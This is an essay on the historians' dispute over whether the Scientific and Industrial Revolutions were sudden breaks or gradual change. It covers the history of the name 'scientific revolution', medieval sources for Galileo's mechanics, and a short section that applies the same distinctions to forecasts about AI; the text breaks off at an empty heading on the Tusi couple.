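# Revolution or gradual change in science and technology: the historians' dispute and the case of AI

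## The question and the terms it needs

Historians use the term "scientific revolution" for the changes in European knowledge of nature between about 1543 and 1700, taken as one event. They use "Industrial Revolution" for the changes in British manufacturing, and in much of British life, between about 1760 and 1830. Both names suggest a break with what came before. Historians have argued for more than a century about whether those breaks happened, and people now argue in much the same way about artificial intelligence (AI).

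### From Copernicus to Newton

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus, a church administrator and astronomer, published *On the Revolutions*, which put the sun at rest near the centre of the universe and set the earth moving around it. Few readers believed him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolaus Copernicus* (2004), most sixteenth-century astronomers thought his great achievement was getting rid of the equant, an off-centre point that the ancient astronomer Ptolemy had used to account for the planets' varying speeds. Johannes Kepler later replaced the planets' circles with ellipses. In 1609 Galileo Galilei, who taught mathematics at Padua, improved the newly invented spyglass and pointed it at the sky, and by March 1610 he had published his discovery of mountains on the moon and four moons around Jupiter. The Inquisition convicted him in 1633 over a book that favoured Copernicus.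 Under house arrest he wrote *Two New Sciences* (1638), a work of mechanics that included his law that a body falling from rest covers a distance proportional to the square of the time.

In England the work became more collective. Robert Boyle ran a series of trials with an air pump that Robert Hooke had designed for him, and published them in the summer of 1660. Gresham College's *Early Science* treats these trials as the intellectual template for the Royal Society, which twelve men founded that November after a lecture on astronomy. The Society studied natural philosophy, as the study of nature and its causes was then called. Its motto, by its own account, means roughly "take nobody's word for it", and it had a journal from 1665. In 1687 Isaac Newton, one of its Fellows, argued in the *Principia* that the planets are held in their orbits by the same kind of force that pulls a stone to the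 ground. Philosophers since Aristotle had held that the heavens and the earth needed separate sciences.

The Industrial Revolution is harder to describe as a series of books and names. Inventors found new ways to spin cotton, smelt iron and get power from steam, and work moved from homes into factories. In 1769, James Watt patented an improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine. The economic historian Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, adds that family life, the status of women and children, poor relief and politics also changed faster in these decades than before.

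### Break or gradual change

One view is that the seventeenth century made a clean break with the past. The historian Herbert Butterfield ranked this break above everything since the rise of Christianity. The opposing view, the continuity thesis, is that early modern science grew out of medieval learning without a radical break. Its defenders examine the supposed revolutionaries closely and find that each still belonged partly to the old traditions. Two entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagree on the question. *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) reports that many historians now doubt there was any single, coherent development to name, and cites Steven Shapin, who opened his 1996 book on the scientific revolution by denying that there had been one. *Galileo Galilei* (2005) names Shapin and insists that there was a scientific revolution.

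Economic historians divide along similar lines. Some think the modern economy arrived suddenly, with the cotton mills and steam power of the late eighteenth century, while others trace it to centuries of slower growth in crafts and trade. The Open University says the two schools go in and out of fashion.

The dispute mixes at least five questions: how fast things changed, how deeply, how widely, whether the change could have reversed, and whether there was a single event at all. Historians who seem to contradict each other are often answering different questions.

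How fast the change was depends on the dates chosen for its start and end. Copernicus's book and Newton's are 144 years apart, and the *Principia* still left problems unresolved in 1687. The worst was a figure for the slow turning of the moon's orbit that was wrong by a factor of two. Mathematicians resolved several of these problems between the late 1730s and the early 1750s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, specialists regarded the theory of gravity as established only by the 1790s, so the period's most celebrated achievement took about a century to be accepted in its own field. Even so, most historians and philosophers, including many who dislike the word "revolution", would grant that the pace of scientific change rose notably in these years.

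A slow change can also go very deep. Aristotle held that the earthly world was made of four elements and the heavens of a fifth, each with its own natural motion. Galileo replaced these with a single kind of matter, and described its behaviour with the mathematics of the balance, the lever and the inclined plane. It is hard to think of a deeper change in physics. Copernicus made a less profound change than his reputation suggests. He moved the earth, but kept the old rule that heavenly bodies travel in circles at uniform speed. He also still held that heavy things press towards the earth's centre, which fitted poorly with his view that the earth was not the centre of the universe.

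The changes in science and industry reached few people at first. At Wittenberg, where astronomers studied Copernicus with unusual care, only Georg Joachim Rheticus, who had persuaded Copernicus to publish, accepted that the earth really moves. The early Royal Society drew its Fellows from professional men and aristocrats, and most Europeans of the time could not have said what a natural philosopher did. Industrial change also began in a small part of the economy. Mokyr, using figures from the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, estimates that farming, building, baking, tailoring and other slow-changing trades made up close to 90 percent of the British economy in 1760.

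A good part of Mokyr's case rests on whether economic gains were later reversed, a question that gets less attention than it should. Britain had grown richer before 1750, but retrenchment and stagnation had followed each spell of growth. After 1760 the gains lasted and further gains built on them. Nobody could have known at the time that they would last, and in 1815 some political economists thought the progress of manufactures was temporary. We can only tell in hindsight whether a change is permanent, which makes it hard to judge a change that is still going on.

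It is also unclear whether the Scientific Revolution was one thing. Nobody has found a widely accepted description that covers 150 years of change in theories, methods, instruments, organisation and social standing, across projects with little in common. Mokyr is not worried by the parallel problem in his own field. He writes that, strictly speaking, the Industrial Revolution did not "happen"; a series of events did, and later historians found it convenient to give them a name. For him, the only issue is whether people understand one another when they use it. But the problem may matter more than he allows. Asking what set the changes off, and whether something similar could happen again, makes sense only if they had a common cause or fed one another, not if they merely fell in the same decades.

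The five answers can be combined in almost any way. The economists Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley produced the figures that did most to lower estimates of the period's growth, yet they write, in a passage Mokyr quotes, of "a genuine Industrial Revolution" in Britain's economic and social structure. They think the change was deep but slow to show up in the growth figures. Someone who hears only that it was slow will think they reject the idea of an industrial revolution.

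### Jumps, bends and changes in kind

"Discontinuity" is too imprecise a word to use in an argument because it can mean any of three kinds of departure from the earlier course of change.

A jump is a sudden rise in the level of something measured, well above its earlier trend. For example, the count of known moons went from one to five in the winter of 1609–10. Jumps are easy to find if one can choose what to count. A bend is a lasting change in the rate of growth, with no sudden rise in level. A change in kind is a change in what people do or think that no single scale can capture. Newton made such a change when he brought the heavens and the earth, which had belonged to separate sciences, under one physics.

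Bends are the easiest to miss while they are happening. An economy that produces 100 units a year and grows by 0.1 percent a year will produce 100 × 1.001¹⁰⁰, or about 110, after a century, a change hardly anyone living in it would notice. If its growth rate rises to 1 percent at the start of that century, output goes from 100 to only 101 in the first year, and no single year looks revolutionary. But after a century it produces 100 × 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 270, a gain that would take roughly a thousand years at the slower rate.

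How sudden a curve looks depends on how much of it the chart shows. Suppose output starts at 100 and grows by 1 percent a year for a thousand years. It reaches about 2.1 million, and half of that is added in the last seventy years. On an ordinary chart of the whole period, the line stays near the bottom for centuries and then rises so steeply at the right-hand edge that something seems to have happened there, even though the growth rate never changed. Any ten years of the same curve, charted alone, look almost straight, with a rise of about 10 percent from end to end.

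Evidence of a bend therefore has to come from a lasting change in the percentages themselves, not from a dramatic picture. The economic historian Jonathan Hughes objected that nobody thinks of the last seventy years as sudden, and that the seventy years from 1760 to 1830 went by no more quickly. Mokyr sees some merit in this but answers that the changes of those years dwarfed the changes of the seventy before in virtually every respect. Both can be right, because Hughes has shown that there was no jump and Mokyr is claiming a bend.

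It also matters which quantity is supposed to have changed pace. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, an essay published by the British Academy, cites estimates by Crafts in which the growth of Britain's total output nearly doubled, from 0.69 percent a year in 1700–60 to 1.32 percent in 1780–1801. Growth in output per head barely changed, going from 0.31 to 0.35 percent a year. Population growth accounts for the difference between the two measures. Patenting turned sharply upward in the late 1750s. Mokyr observes that historians' opinions tend to follow what they study. Historians of technology have mostly been confident of a break, while those who work on national income have lately found little sign of one. He concludes that no test can settle which series "measures" the Industrial Revolution. A writer can still say which series is meant, and much of the dispute is between people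 who have not done so.

### Why people ask it of AI

Some people who build and study AI expect it to change work and research at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Others expect it to spread over decades, as earlier technologies did, with plenty of warning. What governments, firms and workers should do now depends a good deal on who is right.

People tend to confuse two claims in this argument. One is that there is a break in capability, meaning a discontinuity in what the machines can do, and the other is that there is a break in effects, meaning a discontinuity in the resulting output, jobs, discoveries and ways of living. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second, as an example from Mokyr shows. Imagine an economy in which a modern sector makes up 10 percent of output and grows 4 percent a year, while a traditional sector makes up the other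 90 percent and grows 1 percent. Although the modern sector has already had its revolution, the economy as a whole grows by only 1.3 percent, because the traditional sector makes up most of it. Ten years later it is growing by 1.39 percent. After thirty years the modern sector is still only 21 percent of output, and it takes about three-quarters of a century to reach half. The national totals alone would show only gradual change throughout. Mokyr thinks these invented numbers fit the British record rather well and explain why the revolution had so little effect on the wider economy before 1830 or 1840.

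The sum assumes that the modern sector starts small and that its techniques stay inside it. In Britain they also helped other trades. Better transport carried bricks across the country, and gaslight let craftsmen work longer hours. The more a new technique helps the trades around it, the sooner the totals change, so the length of the lag has to be worked out case by case. Effects can also jump without any new capability, as when an old technique suddenly becomes cheap enough for everyone to use.

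The evidence on these questions, for the two older cases and AI, comes from the history of the names, older texts, working practices, testimony from people who lived through the changes, theories of how change happens, growth statistics, and measured performance.

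## How the seventeenth century came to be called a scientific revolution

Nobody in the seventeenth century spoke of "the scientific revolution". The phrase became a standard name only in the twentieth century, as historians who doubt that such an event happened often point out. The strength of this argument depends partly on how the name arose, which is also disputed.

### From a cycle to a break

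The word "revolution" came from astronomy, where it meant a return to the starting point. Copernicus used it in this sense in the title of *On the Revolutions*, which refers to the turning of the heavens. Political writers borrowed the word and kept this meaning. Those who called the overthrow of England's James II in 1688 the Glorious Revolution meant that peace and security had returned after years of conflict.

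In the eighteenth century, French writers began to use the word "revolution" for sweeping change in one direction. Bernard de Fontenelle wrote in 1719 of a well-marked revolution in mathematics, and in 1773 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier hoped to bring about a revolution in physics and chemistry. Thomas Paine later took the phrase "the American Revolution" from writers who had played down the colonists' grievances, and others soon applied the word to the upheavals in France and Haiti. By 1800 it suggested violent and irreversible change.

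Writers on science still occasionally used "revolution" as a metaphor. Charles Darwin hoped in 1859 for a revolution in natural history, and the Cambridge polymath William Whewell had called Francis Bacon the hero of a revolution in scientific method. But nobody was yet writing chapters called "The Scientific Revolution". A reader around 1900 would probably have taken that phrase to mean Darwin's theory, or the new industries based on chemistry and electricity. In 1919 journalists used similar words for Einstein's relativity.

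A passing comparison can come to be treated as a historical event, as happened with Immanuel Kant's supposed "Copernican revolution" in philosophy. Kant had likened his own fresh start to that of Copernicus. Later nineteenth-century writers called it a revolution, and people soon quoted the phrase as if Kant had written it himself.

### American schoolbooks

Most historians of science have credited the name to two mid-twentieth-century authors, Alexandre Koyré and Herbert Butterfield. Steven Shapin holds that Koyré, a Russian-born French philosopher, popularized the phrase from 1939, when he published his studies of Galileo. Butterfield's *The Origins of Modern Science* came out in 1949. The Cambridge historian James Secord rejected this account in *Inventing the Scientific Revolution* (2023). He argues that the name is largely an American product and came out of debates about how to rebuild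 society after the First World War.

In the paper, which also appeared in Turkish as *Bilim Devrimini İcat Etmek* (2024), Secord notes that Butterfield introduced the scientific revolution as "so-called" and as something popularly associated with the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Since Butterfield thought the idea was already popular, he is unlikely to have popularised it himself. Secord found that it was already familiar in American classrooms.

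On his account, Martha Ornstein, an Austrian immigrant with a master's degree in geometry, was the first person to make sustained use of the phrase. In her doctoral thesis at Columbia University, printed in 1913, she asked why universities had contributed so little to the new knowledge of the seventeenth century, and examined the societies in London and Paris that had taken the lead instead. She compared what one person knew in 1600 with what another knew in 1700, and dated the scientific revolution to between 1600 and 1650. To convey how sudden it was, she drew on the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries, who had proposed that new species arise by mutation, in abrupt steps. She thought the work of a few men in the early seventeenth century looked more like a mutation than like the normal, gradual evolution of earlier times.

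This is a claim that knowledge changed in kind and changed fast. Ornstein's comparison of A and B, which are a century apart, shows how much knowledge had changed, but it cannot show that the change was fast, because a steady change could have produced the same difference.

Ornstein also had political reasons to like the idea of sudden breaks. She was treasurer of a league that organised working women to campaign for the vote, and she believed that people who learned to think scientifically would drop outdated attitudes, as the natural philosophers had. She died in a car accident in 1915, and her thesis was hard to find outside Columbia until the University of Chicago Press reprinted it in 1928.

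Her supervisor, James Harvey Robinson, reached a much larger public. Robinson led a movement called the New History, whose members wanted to study the past to better understand present problems. His college textbook of 1902–03 had only five pages on science out of seven hundred, and they focused on the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon. But in *The Mind in the Making* (1921), he called the change that began in the seventeenth century the greatest intellectual revolution in human history. Robinson had not used the phrase "scientific revolution" in the magazine articles behind the book, but added it when he had to write the book's headings. *The Mind in the Making* sold more than 100,000 copies in three years and appeared in eight other languages.

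Robinson asked his readers to imagine half a million years of human development as a life of fifty years. On that scale, farming began only after the forty-ninth birthday, the printing press was two weeks old and the steam engine one week old. Everything since Galileo's telescope would fit into about eleven days. The comparison makes anything recent look sudden, as does a growth chart that covers a thousand years.

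Secord credits schools with making the phrase ordinary, which one bestseller could not have done. Chapters called "The Scientific Revolution" appeared in a sociology textbook of 1927 and a social-science textbook of 1932. Robinson's own chapter appeared in at least two anthologies for pupils preparing for college English. His former assistant Preserved Smith gave the subject more than 150 pages in the first volume of *A History of Modern Culture* (1930), which covers the period from Copernicus's book to Newton's.

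Harold Rugg, a professor of education at Columbia, had the largest audience. By one estimate, more than half of American junior high schools used his social-studies series. His 1932 volume for fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds had a thirty-three-page chapter on the scientific revolution, and he told teachers that no part of the course mattered more. The chapter opened with Galileo at the tower of Pisa. Rugg listed five developments between about 1500 and 1700: better measuring instruments, higher mathematics, new discoveries, a scientific way of thinking with the sciences properly classified, and more discussion among scholars of different nations.

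Secord looks at schoolbooks because he wants to know when "the Scientific Revolution" became what another historian, Harold Cook, calls a brand. Earlier examples of the phrase are easy to find, including one from 1857, but he argues that an isolated use shows only what one author thought. A reader who meets the phrase as a chapter title learns that there is an event of that name, and print runs and school adoptions give some idea of how many readers learned it. This seems the right evidence for his question, but it needs care, because the figure of millions of children is for Rugg's whole series and only one volume had the chapter.

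### The post-war version

Koyré reached New York as a refugee from occupied France and published his first English article on the subject in 1943. Omodeo, in *Ideologies of the Scientific Revolution*, quotes Koyré's claim there that the revolution implied "a radical intellectual 'mutation'". Ornstein had used the word "mutation" thirty years earlier. Koyré mainly meant a shift from rough, qualitative descriptions of nature to exact, quantitative ones, set in a geometrical and infinite space. He thought this shift had happened in the minds of a few great thinkers and denied that society or technology could explain any of it.

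Butterfield brought the idea to students of general history. He ranked the scientific revolution above everything since the rise of Christianity and wrote that it reduced the Renaissance and the Reformation to mere episodes within medieval Christendom. This was a claim about importance, and it is compatible with gradual change. The full title of his book covers the years 1300 to 1800, and he thought of the change as a long one, though readers usually take his claim as the boldest statement of a sudden break. He also called the revolution a creative product of the West. When people spoke of carrying Western civilisation to Japan, he wrote, they meant science and its ways of thinking, not Greek philosophy or Christianity.

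Two books of 1954 confirmed the name from opposite political sides. Rupert Hall, a British historian who admired Koyré, used it in the title of *The Scientific Revolution, 1500–1800*, which a generation of students read. The Irish crystallographer John Desmond Bernal, a Marxist, used it in *Science in History*. Marxists traced the new science to the rise of capitalism and the needs of industry, while Koyré's followers traced it to thought alone. The two sides fought over who should explain the birth of science, but as Omodeo observes, neither doubted that it had happened at a particular time and place.

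Barahona, Becerra-Bressant and colleagues (2025), in *Politics, geopolitics, and the history of science*, replied to Secord that this post-war version is the one that matters. They write that the United States government promoted the history of science as a university subject in the late 1940s, as a weapon in the Cold War. Those involved, including James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted students to learn that the Scientific Revolution had set the West on a course of free and critical thought that the Soviet Union could not share. On this view, the meaning of Robinson's phrase had changed. It had been little more than a label for a period, chosen because it had no religious overtones.

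They also say that Secord never shows that the phrase was widely used between the wars. The sales of *The Mind in the Making* are weak evidence of how many people took up one expression in it. That is a fair point, but they overstate it when they write that he offers no evidence of other uses. He cites a master's thesis of 1924 on the influence of the scientific revolution on the French one, an article on police training, and a study class at the Chicago Woman's Club. They also accuse him of leaving out the philosopher John Dewey, who used the phrase in 1915, but he quotes Dewey's sentence. Without a count, though, he cannot say how common the phrase was.

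Secord's weakest claim is about Thomas Kuhn, who later wrote the best-known theory of scientific revolutions. Secord thinks Kuhn very likely first learned of the seventeenth-century scientific revolution at fifteen, at a progressive school that used Rugg's books. Barahona and colleagues point out that the evidence for this is Kuhn's recollection that the school was good at teaching him to think for himself.

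Most of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. I. Bernard Cohen, Harvard's first professor of the history of science, knew about Robinson but still held that before about 1950 nobody had used the idea in a significant way to organise historical discussion, by which he meant discussion among specialists. George Sarton, who founded the field's main journal, lectured at Harvard in 1936 on the study of the history of science. He compared knowledge to a growing tree and ignored the idea of a scientific revolution, though nearby schools may already have been teaching it. If the name was common in classrooms before scholars built a discipline around it, both accounts are largely right, and Butterfield's "so-called" makes sense.

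### The attack on the name

From the 1980s, specialists turned against the term "the Scientific Revolution". Katharine Park and Lorraine Daston, who edited the *Cambridge History of Science* volume on the period, wrote in 2006 that recent research had called every word of the phrase into question. They doubted that there had been a single enterprise, that it was modern science, and that it was as explosive as the comparison with political revolutions suggests.

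Cunningham and Williams (1993), in *De-centring the 'big picture'*, had gone further. They accepted that historians need some large story, since even the narrowest research assumes one, but they wanted to demolish the story of a seventeenth-century scientific revolution. They argued that science is a distinctly modern and Western activity, invented between 1760 and 1848, and only one of many ways of knowing the world. Someone persuaded by this would still believe in a discontinuity, and in a change in kind, but would date it more than a century later, to the time of the French and Industrial Revolutions rather than that of Galileo and Newton.

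None of this had much effect on the use of the name. In 1998 Mario Biagioli described the scientific revolution as an "undead" category, one that institutions keep going after specialists have stopped believing in it. The name still serves as a title for university courses and books.

Secord (2024), in *Violence and the public narratives of history of science*, makes a different objection, that revolution is the wrong category for science altogether. Political revolutions involve force or the threat of it, whereas scientists mostly use measured language, even in their worst quarrels. Science has often been involved in violence, through conquest, weapons and the silencing of other peoples' knowledge, but hardly ever in the episodes that historians call scientific revolutions. The name therefore draws attention to disputes among specialists and away from the colonies. Newton, for example, held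 shares in a company that traded in slaves, and his calculations relied on information from correspondents around the European empires. Secord concedes that it is unclear what this means for Newton's science.

The argument gives historians reasons to write about other things, and perhaps to choose a less heroic word, but it does not bear on how fast or how deeply European knowledge of nature changed. A reader could accept all of it and still think that Newton's physics broke with Aristotle's.

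Barahona and colleagues write that new knowledge of mapping, calendars, plants, medicine and navigation was appearing at about the same time in Asia, the Americas and much of Africa. If so, Europe's changes were less exceptional than Butterfield and Hall believed. This criticism is about the events rather than the name, so historians can check it against the maps and calendars themselves.

Peter Dear, who wrote a textbook on the early modern scientific revolution in 2001, leaves that period out of *The World as We Know It* (2025), a large history that runs from 1700 to the 1930s. The historian David Wootton, who defends the idea of a scientific revolution, reviewed the book in *The making of modern science*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. He welcomed it as a retreat from social constructivism, the school which holds that people make scientific knowledge much as they make a language or an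 economy, with no privileged access to reality. But he was disappointed that Dear, who he thought was ideally placed to weigh whether science in the modern sense began in the seventeenth century or the nineteenth, never took up the question. Wootton is a party to the dispute, which may bias his account of Dear's change of mind, but he is right that Dear omits the question, and starting in 1700 makes it easier to omit.

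Bycroft (2024), in *A neo-positivist theory of scientific change*, counts three other large histories by professional historians from the first years of the 2020s. He thinks critics and defenders of the scientific revolution are so fixed on it that they overlook how much they disagree among themselves. Historians have dated the invention of science to around 1200, 1650, 1800 and 1850, to some combination of these, and to no period in particular. Thirty years of criticism have not produced an agreed replacement, and Bycroft considers the seventeenth-century answer as good as any of the others.

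### What the history of a name can prove

Even if American reformers promoted the name in the 1920s for their own purposes, it does not follow that they invented the event. "Industrial revolution" became a basic term only from the 1880s, some fifty years after the period it describes, but nobody doubts that Arkwright built mills. Names for long changes tend to come late because people need to see how the changes turned out before they can name them.

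Neither the politics of the name nor its date shows that the scientific revolution was unreal. Within about forty years, the same phrase served campaigners for women's votes and world peace, then Marxists, then Americans who wanted to show that the West was superior to the Soviet Union. Since groups with opposing politics used it, it is hard to see how any one group's use could make the event unreal. Omodeo thinks the politics are essential to understanding the idea, but still calls it reductive to treat the scientific revolution as a historians' construct and ignore the reality it refers to.

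However, the history of the name can weaken some of the arguments for the revolution. Ornstein's revolution lasted fifty years, the one in Smith's title 144, Rugg's about 200, Hall's 300 and Butterfield's 500. These writers used the same name for claims about speed that differ by a factor of ten, so it would be a mistake to cite them together as authorities for a single claim.

Agreement among later historians also counts for less if they all learned the story at school, because their views then share a source. The doubters may not have reached their view independently either, so the number of historians on each side will not settle the dispute. The historian John Heilbron, in a review that Bycroft quotes, described the revisionists as caught in a "tight, re-entrant, Anglo-American whirlpool".

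Robinson's career suggests that he may have exaggerated how little the Middle Ages achieved. He had specialised in the period, and his first doctoral student, Lynn Thorndike, stressed continuity in his writing on medieval magic and experimental science. Yet by 1921 Robinson was describing the Middle Ages as an intellectual wasteland. The war and his hostility to the churches seem to have changed his view more than any new reading of medieval books, and Thorndike later complained that Robinson had become more of a preacher than a researcher. The break Robinson described was so sharp partly because he credited the Middle Ages with almost nothing. Whether they achieved so little depends on what medieval authors wrote about motion and the heavens.

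## Medieval and Islamic sources of the new mechanics and astronomy

Historians who hold the continuity thesis argue mostly from texts. They take a result that readers credit to Galileo or Copernicus, find an earlier author who wrote something very similar, and try to show how the idea could have travelled from one to the other. If they can do this often enough, the supposed break becomes a series of small steps. Most of the argument has been about the law of falling bodies and Copernicus's models of the moon and planets. Scholars at Oxford and Paris had worked out the mathematics of the law by about 1360, and several of Copernicus's models match ones that astronomers in Iran and Syria had devised long before him.

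### Motion at Paris and Oxford

Aristotle taught that whatever moves must have something moving it. A thrown stone is a problem for this view because nothing seems to push it once it leaves the hand. Aristotle answered that the air pushes it. Jean Buridan, who taught at the University of Paris in the first half of the fourteenth century, thought everyday experience refuted this. A smith's wheel keeps spinning after the smith lets go, though no air can get behind it, and a lance pointed at both ends flies as well as one with a blunt tail for the air to push.

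Buridan proposed that a thrower gives a stone an impetus, a power of moving that stays in it until the air's resistance and the stone's weight overcome it. A body receives more impetus the faster it is thrown and the more matter it contains, which is why people can throw a stone farther than a feather. In a falling body, the weight keeps adding impetus, so the body speeds up. Buridan also suggested that God might have given the heavenly spheres their impetus at the creation, and that they would still be turning because nothing resists them.

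At Merton College, Oxford, in the 1330s and 1340s, a group now known as the Oxford calculators worked out how to reason about anything that varies by degrees, whether heat, whiteness or speed. Their best-known result is the mean speed theorem. A body that gains speed evenly covers the same distance as it would in the same time at a steady speed equal to its speed halfway through that time.

Nicole Oresme, a Paris master of the next generation, drew this using a horizontal line for time and, at each moment, a vertical line as tall as the speed. The figure's area gives the distance. A body that accelerates evenly from rest to speed 8 in 4 seconds makes a triangle 4 wide and 8 high, with an area of ½ × 4 × 8 = 16. A body moving steadily at 4 for the same 4 seconds makes a rectangle 4 wide and 4 high, which also has an area of 16. The areas are equal because the part of the rectangle above the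 triangle in the first two seconds is the same size as the part of the triangle above the rectangle in the last two.

Galileo's odd-number rule says that a body accelerating uniformly from rest covers distances in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on in successive equal times. If the body gains 2 units of speed each second, its speed is 0 at the start and 2, 4, 6 and 8 at the ends of the first four seconds. Its mean speeds during those seconds are therefore 1, 3, 5 and 7, which are also the distances it covers, since each interval lasts one second. The total distances are 1, 4, 9 and 16, the squares of the times. In general, the body covers n² units in n seconds, and so n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 units in the nth second, which is always an odd number. A greater acceleration multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the ratios don't change. Oresme had noticed the odd numbers before Galileo.

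### What Galileo added

The calculators used evenly accelerated motion as one of many imaginary cases for training students in logic, and did not claim that anything in nature moves this way. A later scholastic, the Spanish Dominican Domingo de Soto, remarked in the mid-sixteenth century that falling bodies gain speed evenly with time, but he offered no evidence and derived no numerical results from it.

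Galileo asserted it as a fact about the world, worked out what it implied and tested it. A falling ball moves too fast to time by eye, and *Galilei and Huygens* (2025) points out that Galileo had no clock, so he rolled balls down slopes, where they moved more slowly. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) explains that a slope can stand in for a fall because, without friction, a ball coming down it reaches the same speed as one dropped through the same height.

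In *Two New Sciences* Galileo described rolling a bronze ball down a straight, parchment-lined groove in a tilted wooden beam about twelve cubits long. He timed the ball by letting water run from a large vessel through a thin pipe into a cup, then weighing the water. The ball took half as long to cover a quarter of the groove as to cover all of it, as the rule requires, and he wrote that he had repeated such trials a hundred times. *Revisiting the mathematical synthesis of the laws of Kepler and Galileo* (2014) dates his main work with slopes and pendulums to 1602–04, more than thirty years before the book.

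Some people who distrusted Galileo checked the rule themselves. The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli doubted that Galileo had dropped an iron ball as heavy as he claimed, especially since Galileo had not named the tower. *Doubting, Testing, and Confirming Galileo* (2012) translates Riccioli's 1651 report on his own trials at Bologna. In successive equal times his balls fell 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 feet, distances in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Riccioli seems to have timed a few drops first and then tested whether multiples of those times gave the predicted heights, so only some of his figures are fully independent and the agreement is a little less impressive than it looks. Still, despite his initial doubts, he reported that Galileo was right.

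According to *Galileo, Ignoramus*, Thomas Harriot in England and Isaac Beeckman in the Netherlands also found the law, independently of Galileo and at about the same time. When three people reach a result separately within a few years, something they had in common probably prepared them for it. It could have been the old university mathematics of changing speeds or a newer habit of applying mathematics to ordinary events, but the coincidence alone does not show which.

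### Duhem and Crombie for continuity

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and devout Catholic, came across the medieval writers in the early 1900s while tracing the history of statics, the study of bodies in balance. He spent much of the rest of his life reading them. He concluded that modern mechanics had grown out of the teaching of the medieval schools through an unbroken series of barely noticeable improvements. In his account, Buridan's impetus became inertia, the principle that a body left alone keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. He also held that Buridan's remark about the heavens brought them under the same physics as a thrown stone, and that Oresme's triangle reappeared in Galileo's proof. He subtitled a 1913 volume "The Parisian precursors of Galileo".

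Historians can trace fairly easily how medieval ideas about motion reached Galileo. The rules of Heytesbury, one of the calculators, were in print at Venice by 1494. Galileo's student notes mention the "Parisian doctors", and the historian William Wallace traced much of their content to lectures by Jesuits in Rome. In *De Motu*, essays he wrote at Pisa around 1590 and never published, Galileo explained projectiles much as Buridan had, by a force that the thrower impresses on them, but Galileo thought this force faded on its own.

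The Australian historian of mathematics James Franklin, who admires medieval science and calls the Renaissance a myth, nevertheless finds a gap in Duhem's unbroken series. He sees little of importance in most sciences in the two centuries between Oresme and Copernicus, and blames the Black Death. Duhem himself kept a break in the history of science, but moved it back by about three centuries. He thought that if modern science had a date of birth, it was 1277, when the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, some of which implied that God could not do what Aristotle had thought impossible. The condemnation gave scholars a reason to consider empty space and other worlds.

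Alistair Crombie, who taught the history of science at Oxford, proposed a different version in 1953 that focused more on method than on particular results. Robert Grosseteste, a thirteenth-century bishop of Lincoln, had described how to argue from an effect to its possible causes and then rule some of them out by experience. Crombie traced this procedure to Galileo through later writers, including Theodoric of Freiberg, who studied the rainbow around 1305 by shining light through water-filled glass globes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Crombie with Duhem and John Herman Randall, who in 1940 had argued for a similar line of descent through the Aristotelians of Padua, where Galileo taught.

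In 1996 Edward Grant made a more modest claim than Duhem's. He argued that the Middle Ages supplied the foundations that made the change possible: Latin translations of Greek and Arabic works, universities that taught them, and theologians who accepted natural philosophy as a proper study. Grant's claim allows for a later revolution, whereas Duhem denied that there was a sharp change to explain.

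### Koyré's reply and the notebooks

Alexandre Koyré, who did much to spread the idea of a scientific revolution, knew Duhem's material well and used much of it. He accepted that the medieval authors had written these things and that the young Galileo had learned from them. But he argued in his Galileo studies of 1939 that Galileo made progress only when he gave up the theory of impetus.

For an Aristotelian, motion is a process, like ripening or growing warm, that happens to a particular thing, leads somewhere and needs a cause for as long as it lasts. Buridan placed the cause of a thrown stone's motion in the stone rather than in the air, but he still thought there had to be one. In the physics that Galileo began and Descartes and Newton completed, motion at a steady speed is a state, as rest is, and only a change in it needs a cause. Aristotle's world also had a centre where heavy things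 belonged, whereas in the new physics every place was like every other. On this reading, impetus and inertia are answers to different questions, even when they predict the same path for a stone. Similar results, however many, therefore can't rule out the change in kind that Koyré described.

He also answered Crombie. He thought that rules of method do not produce discoveries, and that people usually write them down after a science has begun. Medieval authors who praised experience had done few experiments.

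Koyré then went further and doubted that Galileo had done his experiments. He thought a bronze ball and a leaking vessel of water could not have given the exact results Galileo reported, and he noted that Marin Mersenne, a French friar in touch with most natural philosophers of the day, had also doubted those results. He took the trials for thought experiments that illustrated a conclusion Galileo had reached by reasoning.

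Thomas Settle, a graduate student at Cornell, built the apparatus from Galileo's description and reported in 1961 that it worked as well as Galileo had claimed. This proved that the trials were possible. In the 1970s Stillman Drake went through Galileo's working papers at Florence and found evidence that he had made them. One sheet had a column of eight numbers: 33, 130, 298, 526, 824, 1,192, 1,620 and 2,104. The squares from 1 to 64 were written next to them. If a ball rolls 33 units in the first beat, the rule predicts 33 × 4 = 132 by the end of the second, 33 × 9 = 297 by the end of the third, and 33 × 64 = 2,112 by the end of the eighth. Galileo's figures are all within 2 percent of the predictions, but after the first none is exactly right. They look like measurements, because someone making up data from the rule would have written 132 and 297.

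Galileo did not label the column, so Drake had to infer what it recorded. Drake also had to explain how Galileo marked off equal times so well, and thought Galileo had used the beat of a tune. *Galileo, Ignoramus* describes such a trial, in which the experimenter sets small grooves or bells along the ramp at the distances the rule predicts. If the rule is right, the ball sounds them at an even rhythm, and people can easily hear when a rhythm is uneven. A review of I. Bernard Cohen's *Revolution in Science* in The New York Review of Books states flatly that Koyré was mistaken.

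Koyré was mistaken about the experiments, but his account of how the concepts of motion and space changed does not depend on them and still stands. Drake's evidence counts more against Duhem. In a letter of 1604, Galileo stated the times-squared rule correctly but tried to derive it from the false principle that a falling body's speed grows with the distance it has fallen. If he had taken the rule from the Oxford theorem, he would have started from the principle that speed grows with time. It seems more likely that he measured first and looked for a proof afterwards. The proof he later published uses a triangle very like Oresme's, but it is hard to say whether he remembered it from his student days or came up with it himself.

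### The Tusi couple

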